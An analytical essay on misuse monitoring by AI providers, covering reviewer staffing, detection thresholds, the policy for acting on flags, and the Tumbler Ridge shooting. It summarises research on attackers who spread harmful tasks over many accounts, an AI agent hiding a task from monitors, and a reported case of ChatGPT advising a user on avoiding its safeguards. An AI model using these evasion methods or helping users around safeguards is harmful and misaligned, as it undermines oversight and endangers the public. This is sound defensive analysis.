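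OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the exchanges that its classifiers flag, and staff may read them. This arrangement doesn't cover unflagged exchanges, although they might contain an innocent explanation for the flagged ones or the ordinary-looking part of a plan.

Anthropic at first took a different approach, and from 9 June 2026 it required prompts and replies for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, even for organisations that had zero retention for other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default, and only a small set of approved reviewers can open them, for example after an automated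 flag. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with OpenAI's new system.

The two companies' approaches soon became more similar. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic confirmed that his company was working on monitoring within customers' own infrastructure. The Stack quotes him explaining that unusual activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour".

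Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was in beta testing by late November. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic, across sessions and accounts, for signs of serious misuse. They check for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for stolen credentials. A thief's requests are added to the rightful owner's history, so a sudden change in behaviour may be the best clue that credentials were stolen. CUSUM detects this kind of change.

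Anthropic sends the flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. This makes sense for a bank, whose security team knows what its employees are supposed to be doing. It would be a poor way to catch someone who set up a company to misuse the model, so its effectiveness depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts.

Anthropic has also described using hierarchical summarisation for Claude's use of computers. A model summarises individual interactions, then summarises those summaries to show what an account has been doing overall. This can reveal an operation whose separate steps look harmless. It also makes long histories practical to read, but the overall summary can't include details that the first summaries left out.

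A limit on how long text can be stored affects a running score less than it affects someone reading the account's history. If an attacker's 200 exchanges were spread evenly over six months, a 30-day window would hold only about 33 of them, with three or four flags. CUSUM needs just one number for each account, so a provider could in principle delete the text and keep the score. But then nobody could check an alarm by finding out whether the flags all came from one chapter of a novel, and an improved classifier couldn't rescore the old exchanges.

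### When accounts and people don't match

A shared account mixes evidence about several people. Suppose 20 ordinary users share one account and have 200 exchanges each. The account has a 5% chance of five or more false flags, compared with 1 in 14 million if only one of them used it. If one of the 20 is an attacker, the others' harmless exchanges also lower the proportion of exchanges that are flagged, so a provider that looks at the proportion instead of the number may miss the attacker.

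A user who opens a new account starts again with a score of zero. If the attacker in the example divided his exchanges evenly between two accounts, each would still have a 98% chance of reaching five flags. But the more accounts he used, the weaker the evidence in each would be. A ban can also reset the score if the user returns under another name, as the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, did.

Providers can link accounts that appear to belong to the same person, for example because they share a payment card, a device or a network address. These clues vary greatly in strength. Accounts that share a bank card are probably closely connected, while accounts that share a university's network may belong to strangers.

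Linking has a base-rate problem of its own. A billion accounts form about 500 million billion possible pairs, and almost none belong to one person. Even if a matching program wrongly linked only one pair in a trillion, it would create 500,000 false links. A provider can avoid most of these by comparing only accounts that already have something specific in common, or only those that are suspicious for another reason. A false link can harm an innocent user by adding a stranger's flags to their score.

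A company can combine evidence only from exchanges on its own services, so if someone uses both ChatGPT and Claude, each provider sees only part of the record. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, but they would also share their mistakes, and an innocent user flagged by one company might then lose access to several services.

### Experiments with harm spread over many requests

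Researchers have begun to test whether monitors can recognise a harmful task when each request looks harmless on its own. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) provides a set of questions for this purpose. A weak model can only guess at the answers, a strong model with safeguards refuses the questions, and a strong model without safeguards can answer them. An attacker who gets the right answer therefore probably had help from the strong model rather than from something freely available.

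The defender in this benchmark can keep a record of each user's past exchanges and block the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. The benchmark scores defences on detecting attacks within and across sessions and on leaving benign users alone. It assumes that each user has a stable identifier, although its creators acknowledge that attackers may change accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026) drops that assumption. It covers harmful cybersecurity tasks that an attacker spreads over many accounts or contexts so that each transcript looks benign. The monitor groups similar transcripts from different users as they arrive and passes the rare group that looks suspicious to a language model, which reads the transcripts together. This is a cascade like those that screen single exchanges, except that the second stage examines a group of conversations.

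The researchers compared their monitor with a matched one that lacked its memory. The monitor with memory detected more of the attacks and caught them earlier, while adding negligible delay for most traffic. When the researchers attacked their own system with full knowledge of how it worked, it also caught people developing a jailbreak across several accounts. But a determined attacker who disguised the work well, or who had a strong jailbreak, could still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

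These encouraging results suggest that a provider doesn't always need to know who owns an account. But grouping by content is likely to produce false positives of its own. Students on a security course may all send similar requests in the same week, and as a group they would presumably look much like a coordinated attack.

A longer record helps only if the monitor uses it well. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Hills and colleagues tested monitors on an AI agent that spread a hidden task over several sets of changes to a program. Showing a monitor more of the history didn't expose the agent, and only a monitor that kept track of suspicion as it built up caught it. The test involved a misbehaving AI rather than a malicious user, but the finding supports the idea behind CUSUM, that a monitor needs to add up small pieces of evidence.

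Evidence can also be combined across accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes an experiment on model extraction, in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers to many queries. The provider examines a week of activity from all its accounts together to decide whether a coordinated campaign is under way. Each colluding account sends only as many queries as a typical innocent one, so any signal has to come from how the accounts' queries relate to one another. The test is allowed to raise a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks without a campaign. After an alarm, it produces a short list of accounts for review.

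Changing the unit from users to weeks makes the base rate far less extreme. If one week in 100 contained a campaign, and the test detected 80% of them, about 45% of its alarms would be real. If one week in 1,000 contained a campaign, about 7% would be real, which is still far higher than in most of the searches for individual attackers considered so far. But this approach depends on coordination, so it can't detect someone who plans a shooting alone.

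The experiment also distinguishes two ways of setting the threshold. A real provider has to set it in advance, using past weeks. Researchers can set it using the same weeks they are testing, which shows how well a method ranks campaigns above ordinary weeks but overstates what the provider could achieve. The paper labels every result that uses a threshold set the second way.

The paper's data are much less realistic than its thresholds. The researchers used WildChat and treated each network address as an account, which merges people who share an address. The weekly samples contained 64 to 364 accounts. The 50 colluding accounts that the researchers inserted made up 14% to 50% of the sample. In the service the test was meant to represent, 50 colluders among 100,000 real accounts would be 0.05%, so the proportion of attackers in the test was at least 280 times higher.

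## How many flags people can review

People have to review what a provider flags, whether it flags single exchanges or whole accounts. In the billion-user example, they would have to review about a million flags, 90 of them for attackers. The number of reviewers limits how many attackers the provider can find.

### OpenAI's review procedure

OpenAI described its procedure for reviewing flags in April 2026. When software flags an account or conversation, a trained reviewer reads the flagged text, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says people need to review flags because software may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers work in secure systems that limit what they can see about the user.

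The reviewer decides whether the user has broken the rules or may carry out an act of violence, and can also send the case for more detailed review, dismiss it or lower its priority. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, other staff investigate in depth and use structured criteria to assess the overall risk. OpenAI reserves this stage for a "limited subset" of cases, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

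The procedure is a cascade of human reviews, with a quick reading first and a slower one for the few cases that seem to need it. OpenAI's description omits how many flags arrive, how many reviewers the company employs and how long they spend on each case.

### How many reviewers a provider needs

Suppose a provider raises 1 million flags a month and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, but training, meetings and breaks might leave 125 hours for reading. Then:

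reviewers = flags × minutes per flag ÷ (60 × 125)

This gives about 1,300 reviewers, which a large company could afford. But the number grows in proportion to the flags. If a provider handled 5 billion exchanges a day and sent 0.05% of them to reviewers, the share that Anthropic's cascade flagged, it would have 75 million flags a month and need 100,000 reviewers. A threshold that works for blocking replies can therefore flag far too many exchanges for people to investigate.

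Ten minutes per flag is also a compromise, since one minute may be enough to recognise a scene from a novel, while an account with hundreds of conversations could take hours. If reviewers spent one minute on every flag and an hour on the most worrying 2%, the provider would need only about 290 reviewers. However, a one-minute review could miss an attacker whose messages look ordinary at first glance.

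Even a small shortage of reviewers causes long delays. If a million flags arrive each month and reviewers can read 900,000, the backlog after six months is 600,000. If reviewers read flags in the order they arrive, a new flag then waits about 20 days, which is too long if the user plans to attack next week.

### How staffing limits detection

A provider with a fixed number of reviewers has to set its flagging threshold high enough for them to keep up, and a higher threshold misses more attackers.

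The following table covers the earlier detector, which catches 90 of 100 attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion innocent users. It assumes that attackers' and innocent users' scores both follow bell curves of the same width.

| Reviewers | Flags they can read in a month | False positive rate | Attackers among those flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,300 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 90 |
| about 130 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 74 |
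| about 13 | 10,000 | 0.001% | 54 |
| 1 or 2 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 35 |

A team of 13 can reach more than half of the attackers, and a team of 1,300 reaches 36 more attackers. The small teams would probably do worse in practice, because many of the highest scores would belong to legitimate specialists. Adding users has a similar effect to cutting staff. If the provider grew to 2 billion users and kept 1,300 reviewers, it would have to halve its false positive rate, which would lower its detection rate from 90% to about 86%.

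The order in which reviewers read flags can matter more than the exact threshold. Suppose the provider keeps the lower threshold, raises a million flags and has 130 reviewers read them in order of arrival. The reviewers can read a tenth of the flags and reach about nine attackers. If they start with the highest scores instead, they reach 74.

Ranking also makes changes in workload easier to handle. If flags are selected by a fixed threshold and not ranked, reviewers run out of them on a quiet day and leave an arbitrary selection unread on a busy one. Ranking lets reviewers start with the highest-priority flags and stop when their time runs out. Google's Content Safety API, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists for developers, assigns images a review priority for this purpose.

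For serious attackers, the ranking should account for the possible harm and how soon it might happen, as well as the probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 50 people means more expected deaths than a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that would kill one. These estimates would be crude, but a ranking by probability alone would put the second case first.

Ranking doesn't replace random audits of low-scoring accounts. OpenAI says its experts review possible child abuse only when a classifier flags it, so their reviews can't reveal what the classifier missed.

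### Could people read everything?

Around 2023, two contributors to an AI safety forum debated the cost of human monitoring. One estimated the cost of checking every query to ChatGPT Plus, a $20 monthly subscription. At 300 queries a month and 15 seconds per query, each subscriber would create 1.25 hours of reading a month. That would cost $6.25 if reviewers earned $5 an hour, and $18.75 if they earned $15.

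The same contributor used Google Search as a model for a mature AI service. Checking 3 trillion searches a year at one cent each would cost $30 billion, about two-thirds of the contributor's estimate of Google's profit from search. The contributor concluded that full monitoring would not be prohibitively expensive, but that many companies would be reluctant or unable to pay for it.

The estimate of one cent per search assumes that a reviewer paid $5 an hour checks 500 searches an hour, or one every seven seconds. At 15 seconds each, as in the ChatGPT estimate, the bill would be about $63 billion, more than the estimated profit of $44 billion. An exchange with a chatbot also tends to be longer than a search query, so reading every exchange is probably even less practical than reading every search.

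The other contributor replied that people need to read only the most suspicious 0.01% to 1% of queries, as ranked by software. In the reply's main example, reviewers read 0.1% of the queries to a service for biologists. An attacker needs 100 queries to prepare a biological weapon, and the software has only a 5% chance of flagging each one. The chance that reviewers see at least one of them is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

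The first contributor summarised this standard as 5% precision with a 0.1% false positive rate, but the 5% is a detection rate. If one exchange in 100 million is relevant to an attack, about one in 2 million flags from a detector with these rates would be correct. For 5% precision, about one query in 950 would have to come from an attacker.

The 99.4% also depends on each query having an independent 5% chance of being flagged. Suppose instead that one attacker in ten is careless and has half of his queries flagged, while the other nine disguise their queries well enough that none are flagged. The average detection rate per query is still 5%, but the provider catches only about 10% of attackers. If an attacker needs only 12 queries, the chance of catching him falls to 46% even when the detections are independent.

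Reading 0.1% of queries may be feasible on a small service for biologists. On ChatGPT, with 3 billion messages a day, it would mean reading 3 million flags a day. At ten minutes per flag, that would take about 120,000 reviewers, and they would have to read each flag before the attacker finished preparing.

The reply did say that with more than 200 attackers, one would probably get through. It proposed that the provider either close the service or pay for more review if more than three FBI investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with its models were open at once. This would help if the number of known attackers rose, but unnoticed attackers would not trigger it.

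The two contributors also disagreed about evasion. The first noted that attacks on detection systems often succeed at least half the time. The second answered that testers could usually keep trying until something worked, while a provider could ban a user after a failed attempt. The first agreed that bans would probably help a lot, but neither had results from a system that used them.

### Why reviewers miss rare cases

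The capacity calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every attacker, but in the billion-user example, a reviewer who reads 750 flags a month would see an attacker about once every 15 months. Psychologists have found that people get worse at spotting things they rarely see.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people who searched images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and cancers in mammograms.

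Professional training doesn't seem to prevent the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same pattern as novices. It suggests two likely causes: when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

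Several remedies have failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Having a second person check the same images reduced the effect in one study but not in another, and would double the staff a provider needs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven measures Wolfe's group tried helped people detect more rare targets. The group inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly, but this also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

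*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 102 students, who looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, helped the students find more targets in the ordinary trials, with no detectable rise in false alarms. In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O, and improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials.

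Airports already do something like this by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A provider could add invented attackers' accounts to those its reviewers check, which would also show how many attackers the reviewers miss. But in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, one trial in six was an extra one. At that ratio, the provider would need about 1,600 reviewers instead of 1,300. Invented bioweapon cases also might do little to help reviewers notice someone planning a shooting.

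If reviewers missed 30% of the attackers in the billion-user example, they would find 63 of the 90. If they also raised false alarms as often as the students, who reported a T that wasn't there in about 1.1% of trials, they would wrongly uphold about 11,000 flags on innocent users. Fewer than 1% of the flags they upheld would then concern attackers, which is a good reason to investigate further before acting.

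These rates may not carry over to reading conversations. The experiments tested quick searches of images, while a reviewer spends minutes judging what someone meant. It is also unclear whether reviewers would miss threats or report too many. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people overlooked rare targets only when they received feedback on their answers. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes broadened their idea of the rare category and put too many items in it. Reviewers at an AI provider seldom learn whether a user they dismissed was dangerous, so they could start seeing threats in harmless fiction.

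People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop checking them properly, a problem known as alert fatigue. Doctors, for instance, override a large share of the drug-safety warnings their software displays. This habit is hard to correct because overriding a warning is often the right decision. A reviewer who dismissed all million flags without reading them would be right 99.99% of the time, so a provider can't use accuracy to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

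Reviewers can also recognise a danger and still disagree about how to respond, as OpenAI's staff did over the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

### What AI investigators add

A language model can read an account's whole history quickly and doesn't tire after 10,000 harmless cases. It can summarise the account, pick out the messages that matter and suggest a priority for review. At a child-safety hackathon described in Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*, OpenAI helped companies combine a fast classifier with a model that reasons from a written policy, partly to rely less on human review.

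An AI investigator could greatly reduce the number of human reviewers a provider needs. Suppose it examines the million flagged accounts and sends reviewers 90% of the attackers and 1% of the innocent users. The reviewers then have about 10,000 accounts to read, including those of 81 attackers, so the provider needs 13 reviewers instead of 1,300. But the 1% has to be measured on accounts that already look suspicious. If the investigator sends reviewers 10% of the innocent users in that group, the provider needs about 130 reviewers.

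The AI investigator helps most when the classifier made a mistake because it lacked context. For example, if a flagged description of a bombing comes from chapter 12 of a thriller, a model that reads the other 11 chapters can recognise it as fiction. The investigator helps less when the whole record is ambiguous. If a classifier flags a virologist because her questions resemble an attacker's, a second model that reads the same questions may make the same mistake. An attacker who invents a convincing research project might fool both models. Like any second stage, the investigator examines only the users whom the classifier flags, so it can't catch the ten attackers whom the classifier missed.

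Human reviewers may not catch the investigator's mistakes if they read only its summaries. A summary that leaves out an obvious joke can make an innocent person look dangerous, so reviewers need to be able to check each claim against the original messages.

Checking the accounts that the AI dismisses is even harder. In this example it dismisses about 990,000, nine of which belong to attackers. If people read 3,000 of them at random, they would have less than a 3% chance of finding any attackers. The provider would learn more by planting invented attackers among the flagged accounts, if they resembled real ones.

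### OpenAI's image classifier

A better classifier can also reduce reviewers' work, and OpenAI has published figures for one that detects child sexual abuse images. The company announced it on 16 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). The classifier examines what an image shows, so it can find new abuse images that don't match any known file. It gives each image a risk score, which reviewers use to decide which to look at first.

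Business Standard reports that in early internal evaluations, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing system and found about the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first result, because finding about as many abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flagged image about 1.9 times as likely to be abusive.

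El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* also reports that people reviewing images from real use confirmed 72% of the classifier's flags as new abuse material. If both results describe similar images, the older system's precision was about 37%, so 626 of every 1,000 images it flagged would have been false positives. On the same images, the new classifier would flag 520, of which 146 would be false positives, about 77% fewer than the older system's.

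This is a substantial gain for the reviewers and spares them many disturbing images. But the figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and finding about as many abusive images as before doesn't show how many both systems missed.

The search for serious attackers starts with much lower precision. In the billion-user example, cutting flags by 48% while catching the same number of attackers would reduce the reviewers needed from about 1,300 to 700, but only about one flag in 5,800 would then be correct.

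### Passing the work to the police

A provider can also reduce its own review work by sending doubtful cases to someone else. At a 2026 trial in New Mexico, a child-protection investigator testified that Meta's use of AI to flag child abuse was inundating investigators with false claims and straining the resources they needed to find real abusers, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*.

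Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) report in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* that state officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed the volume on federal reporting law. This testimony came from opposing sides in a lawsuit and doesn't establish what share of the reports was useless. A measured false-positive rate is available for Amazon's retracted reports (99.6%), but those reports came from scanning training data rather than monitoring users.

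The volume of reports is a burden even if most are sound. CBS News found that Meta submitted more than half of the 20.5 million reports NCMEC received in 2024. Just reading 10 million reports in a year, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,100 people.

Sinha's explanation is plausible given the incentives. A provider can face legal penalties for failing to report abuse it knows about, while the police do most of the work created by an unnecessary report. The police also start with less information than the provider. If the provider could clear someone with a ten-minute review of the account's history, and an officer without that history would need two hours, skipping the review multiplies the total work by 12.

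OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for reporting standards that would give investigators more usable reports and reduce their workload. The company is also offering specialist child-safety units in the US an AI tool that reviews long chat logs, looks for connections between people or cases, and builds timelines with links to the original sources. The tool could help an officer get through a long report faster, but it can't supply context that the provider left out.

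## What to do about a flagged user

Even after a careful review, a provider can only estimate the probability that a flagged user is an attacker. How high that probability should be depends on the action the provider is considering. A warning takes up a few seconds of an innocent novelist's time. A police visit could frighten the novelist's family and leave a lasting record, so it needs much stronger evidence.

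### When to act

Let p be the probability that a user is an attacker, C1 the harm of acting against an innocent user, and C2 the harm averted by acting against an attacker. Acting causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × C1 and averts an expected harm of p × C2, so it is worthwhile when:

p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If acting against an innocent user does as much harm as failing to act against an attacker, the provider should act only when the user is more likely than not to be an attacker. If failing to act against an attacker does 99 times as much harm, a 1% probability is enough.

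C2 is smaller than the harm of the attack, because an action may fail to prevent the attack. For example, a ban achieves little if the attacker soon opens another account. The numbers in the following table are illustrative. One unit is the harm of showing a warning to an innocent user, and an attack does 1 million units of harm.

| Action | Harm to an innocent user (C1) | Chance of preventing the attack | Harm averted (C2) | Threshold |
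|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Restricted model | 20 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Identity check | 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Ban | 2,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 3.8% |
| Referral | 50,000 | 30% | 300,000 | 14% |

In the billion-user example, a user with a single flag has about a 0.009% chance of being an attacker, which is too low even for a warning. Among the 10,000 accounts the AI investigator passes to reviewers, the chance is 0.8%, which would justify an identity check but not a ban.

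If more than one action passes its threshold, the provider should choose the one with the largest net benefit. At a 5% probability that the user is malicious, a ban prevents 2,500 units of expected harm and causes 1,900, for a net benefit of 600. An identity check has a net benefit of about 1,400. The ban becomes the better choice only above a probability of about 9%.

The threshold also applies to each user's probability of being an attacker, not to a group's average. Suppose ten of 100 flagged users each have a 50% chance of being an attacker, and the other 90 are almost certainly innocent. The average is about 5%, which is above the threshold for a ban, but banning all 100 would punish 90 people without good reason.

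If an attack were 100 times worse, the threshold for a referral would fall to about 0.17%, and the provider would be willing to report 600 innocent people to reach one attacker. This assumes that the police would investigate every report equally thoroughly. With so many reports, they would probably have less time for each one, which would reduce the chance of preventing an attack and push the threshold back up.

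### Steps short of a ban

OpenAI has recently added several milder responses. On 30 October 2026 it said ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed to be fixating on violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. After several such chats, the company may temporarily pause the account. An innocent user can recover from either fairly easily.

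The same announcement included restrictions on access. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, and will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. A limit on everyone doesn't require the provider to guess who is dangerous, but it means historians get less detail too.

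A warning can produce new evidence as well as discourage the user. The Indian Express reports that when people try to generate sexual material involving children, OpenAI warns them, directs them to support and suspends them for 24 hours. The company permanently bans those who repeatedly break the rules.

Suppose a provider warned the 10,000 users in the AI investigator's group, and 80% of the attackers persisted but only 10% of the innocent users did. Persisting would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the probability that a user is an attacker from 0.8% to about 6%, enough for a ban. The ratio would be lower if many of the innocent users were specialists, who persist because they need the answer. A careful attacker might also respond to the warning by hiding the plan better.

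Identity checks work best when they can answer the question that led to the flag, such as whether a user is an adult. OpenAI predicts which users are under 18 and gives them a more restricted ChatGPT. Adults it misjudges can prove their age through a verification company called Persona, losing some time and privacy in the process. A passport can't show whether someone is planning an attack, so checking the identity of a suspected malicious user is mainly useful for discouraging people who want to stay anonymous and making it harder for banned users to return.

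Parents can sometimes intervene where a provider can't, such as by locking away a gun. Since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. Alerting parents is less drastic than calling the police, but it only reaches families with linked accounts, and a parent may not know how to judge the danger.

### Counting wrongful bans

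Providers need a way to correct mistaken bans. OpenAI lets users appeal, but in its October announcement it didn't say how many accounts it had banned or paused, or how many chats it had ended. Even a provider that publishes the number of appeals and reversals hasn't measured how many bans were wrong, because many innocent people never appeal and some who do will lose.

The number of wrongful bans can be estimated as:

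wrongful bans = reversals ÷ (a × r)

Here a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and r is the share of those appeals that succeed. The formula assumes that the provider reverses only wrongful bans.

The share of bans reversed on appeal can understate the share that were wrong. Suppose a provider bans 1 million accounts, receives 50,000 appeals and reverses 2,500 bans, or 0.25% of all bans. If only 20% of wrongly banned users appeal, and half of them succeed, there were 25,000 wrongful bans, or 2.5%. The share of appeals that succeeded, 5%, would overstate the rate of wrongful bans, since people who know they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal.

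The provider could do better by having a new reviewer, who doesn't know the first decision, check a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed. Among 1,000 such bans, a wrongful-ban rate of 2.5% would produce about 25 disagreements if the second reviewer were always right. This would find careless errors, such as mistaking a screenplay for a plan, but would help less where the text is ambiguous.

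A low reversal rate may also be a poor measure of how many attackers the provider has banned. For example, if a teenager repeatedly asks for bomb instructions as a joke, the provider can correctly uphold the ban because the requests broke its rules, even though the teenager is not an attacker.

### Vetting specialists

Many of the false flags in the earlier examples come from legitimate specialists. Under vetted access, a provider checks who these specialists are and what work they do, then gives those it approves capabilities that it withholds from other users. OpenAI does this for security work through Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has an equivalent. Vetting spares specialists from refusals and also changes the base rate of malicious users among everyone else.

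Suppose 1 million specialists, 50,000 other innocent people and 50 attackers ask for detailed help with dangerous viruses. About one in 21,000 of them is an attacker. The provider vets the specialists and approves 950,000 of them, along with five attackers who get past the check. That leaves 100,000 innocent people and 45 attackers without approval, so about one in 2,200 is an attacker. A person in this group is roughly nine times as likely to be an attacker as a person in the original group, although the detector hasn't changed.

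Lacking approval is now itself evidence that a user is malicious, because 90% of the attackers lack it and less than 10% of the innocent people do. The provider can also refuse the capability to anyone without approval. A specialist who hasn't applied then loses some time, while an attacker has to give up, go elsewhere or risk being caught by the check.

Vetting has to reach nearly all specialists to solve this problem. In the account-history example, a million specialists reduced the precision of the five-flag rule to about one in 10,000. If the provider vetted 95% of them and judged their accounts separately, about 49,000 of the unvetted specialists would still cross the threshold. Even if the vetted group included no attackers, precision would rise only to about one in 490.

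Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a separate service for biology. The general model would refuse risky biology questions, and approved users could ask them on a more closely monitored service. This service would be much easier to monitor because it would be small. If 100,000 biologists each had 200 exchanges a month, and reviewers read the most suspicious 0.1%, they would read 20,000 exchanges a month. At ten minutes each, that would take about 27 reviewers, compared with about 120,000 for ChatGPT.

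One objection is that a qualified insider would pass the check. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could be tried. Someone with his credentials would presumably have easily gotten access to a service for biologists. Vetting might even help such a person, since an approved user gets answers that others don't.

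Supporters can reply that an experienced insider already has much of the knowledge and equipment, and so gains less from a model than a novice would. The provider also knows the insider's name and employer, and can ask whether a suspicious request fits the approved project. The reply is persuasive about novices, who far outnumber insiders and have the most to gain from a model, but it is weaker for a scientist who lacks only one skill that the model could supply. Approval should therefore change how a provider interprets an account's activity, but the provider should keep monitoring it.

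Vetting also creates problems for honest people. A security tester who works alone may have no employer to vouch for them, and some researchers will not want to hand over identity documents. Vetting hardly helps with other kinds of violence, because people who write crime fiction or talk about their anger have no professional credential to show, and someone planning a shooting may need no specialist capability from the model.

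### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed what to do, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian news article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Some thought the posts might point to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police.

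The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account for the "furtherance of violent activities" but concluded that the case fell short of its standard for a referral, which at the time was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026).

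Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't discover until after the attack. *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged people to open new accounts after theirs were deactivated.

On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed a teaching assistant and five children at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shootings.

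The software flagged the account and some of the people who read it recognised the danger, but the provider made the wrong decision about how to respond. The ban probably made that mistake harder to correct, because a provider can't watch a banned user unless it finds their next account. Waiting for clearer evidence makes sense while the provider can still watch the user, but much less sense once it has closed the account.

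It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's information might have changed how they treated the case, or it might only have added to the concerns they already had.

OpenAI later told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it would refer the user to the police if it found that account today, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. The company said it had refined its criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and was improving its detection of banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community for not alerting the police.

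OpenAI seems to have changed how it applies the standard more than how it words it. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that OpenAI said in 2025 it might refer an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's April 2026 version still requires an imminent and credible risk, but staff can now find one even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. An attack eight months away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would now refer the account, its staff must be reading "imminent" more broadly or giving more weight to other signs.

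The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that the attacker had used the first account to discuss attacking a well-known shopping mall, and that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to avoid its safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If the report is right, the user had named a possible target before the ban. That makes the decision harder to defend, though a named place can also appear in fiction.

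Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits accusing OpenAI of wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. On 21 September 2026, British Columbia also sued the company in California, claiming that it should have warned the police. OpenAI maintains that the information it had in 2025 did not meet its threshold for doing so. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) points out that no court has found OpenAI legally responsible, and warns against assuming that the chatbot caused the attack or that one report would certainly have prevented it.

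### How many similar accounts were harmless?

The Tumbler Ridge account looks like an obvious case now because we know an attack followed. Estimating how likely an attack was in June 2025 requires knowing how many users wrote similar things and harmed nobody, a number OpenAI hasn't published.

If one of 20 similar accounts led to an attack, the rate was 5%, and if one of 2,000 did, it was 0.05%. Both rates are below the 14% threshold for a referral in the table above. If an attack did ten times as much harm as the table assumes, the threshold would fall to 1.6%. Referring all 20 accounts would then be justified, but referring all 2,000 would not.

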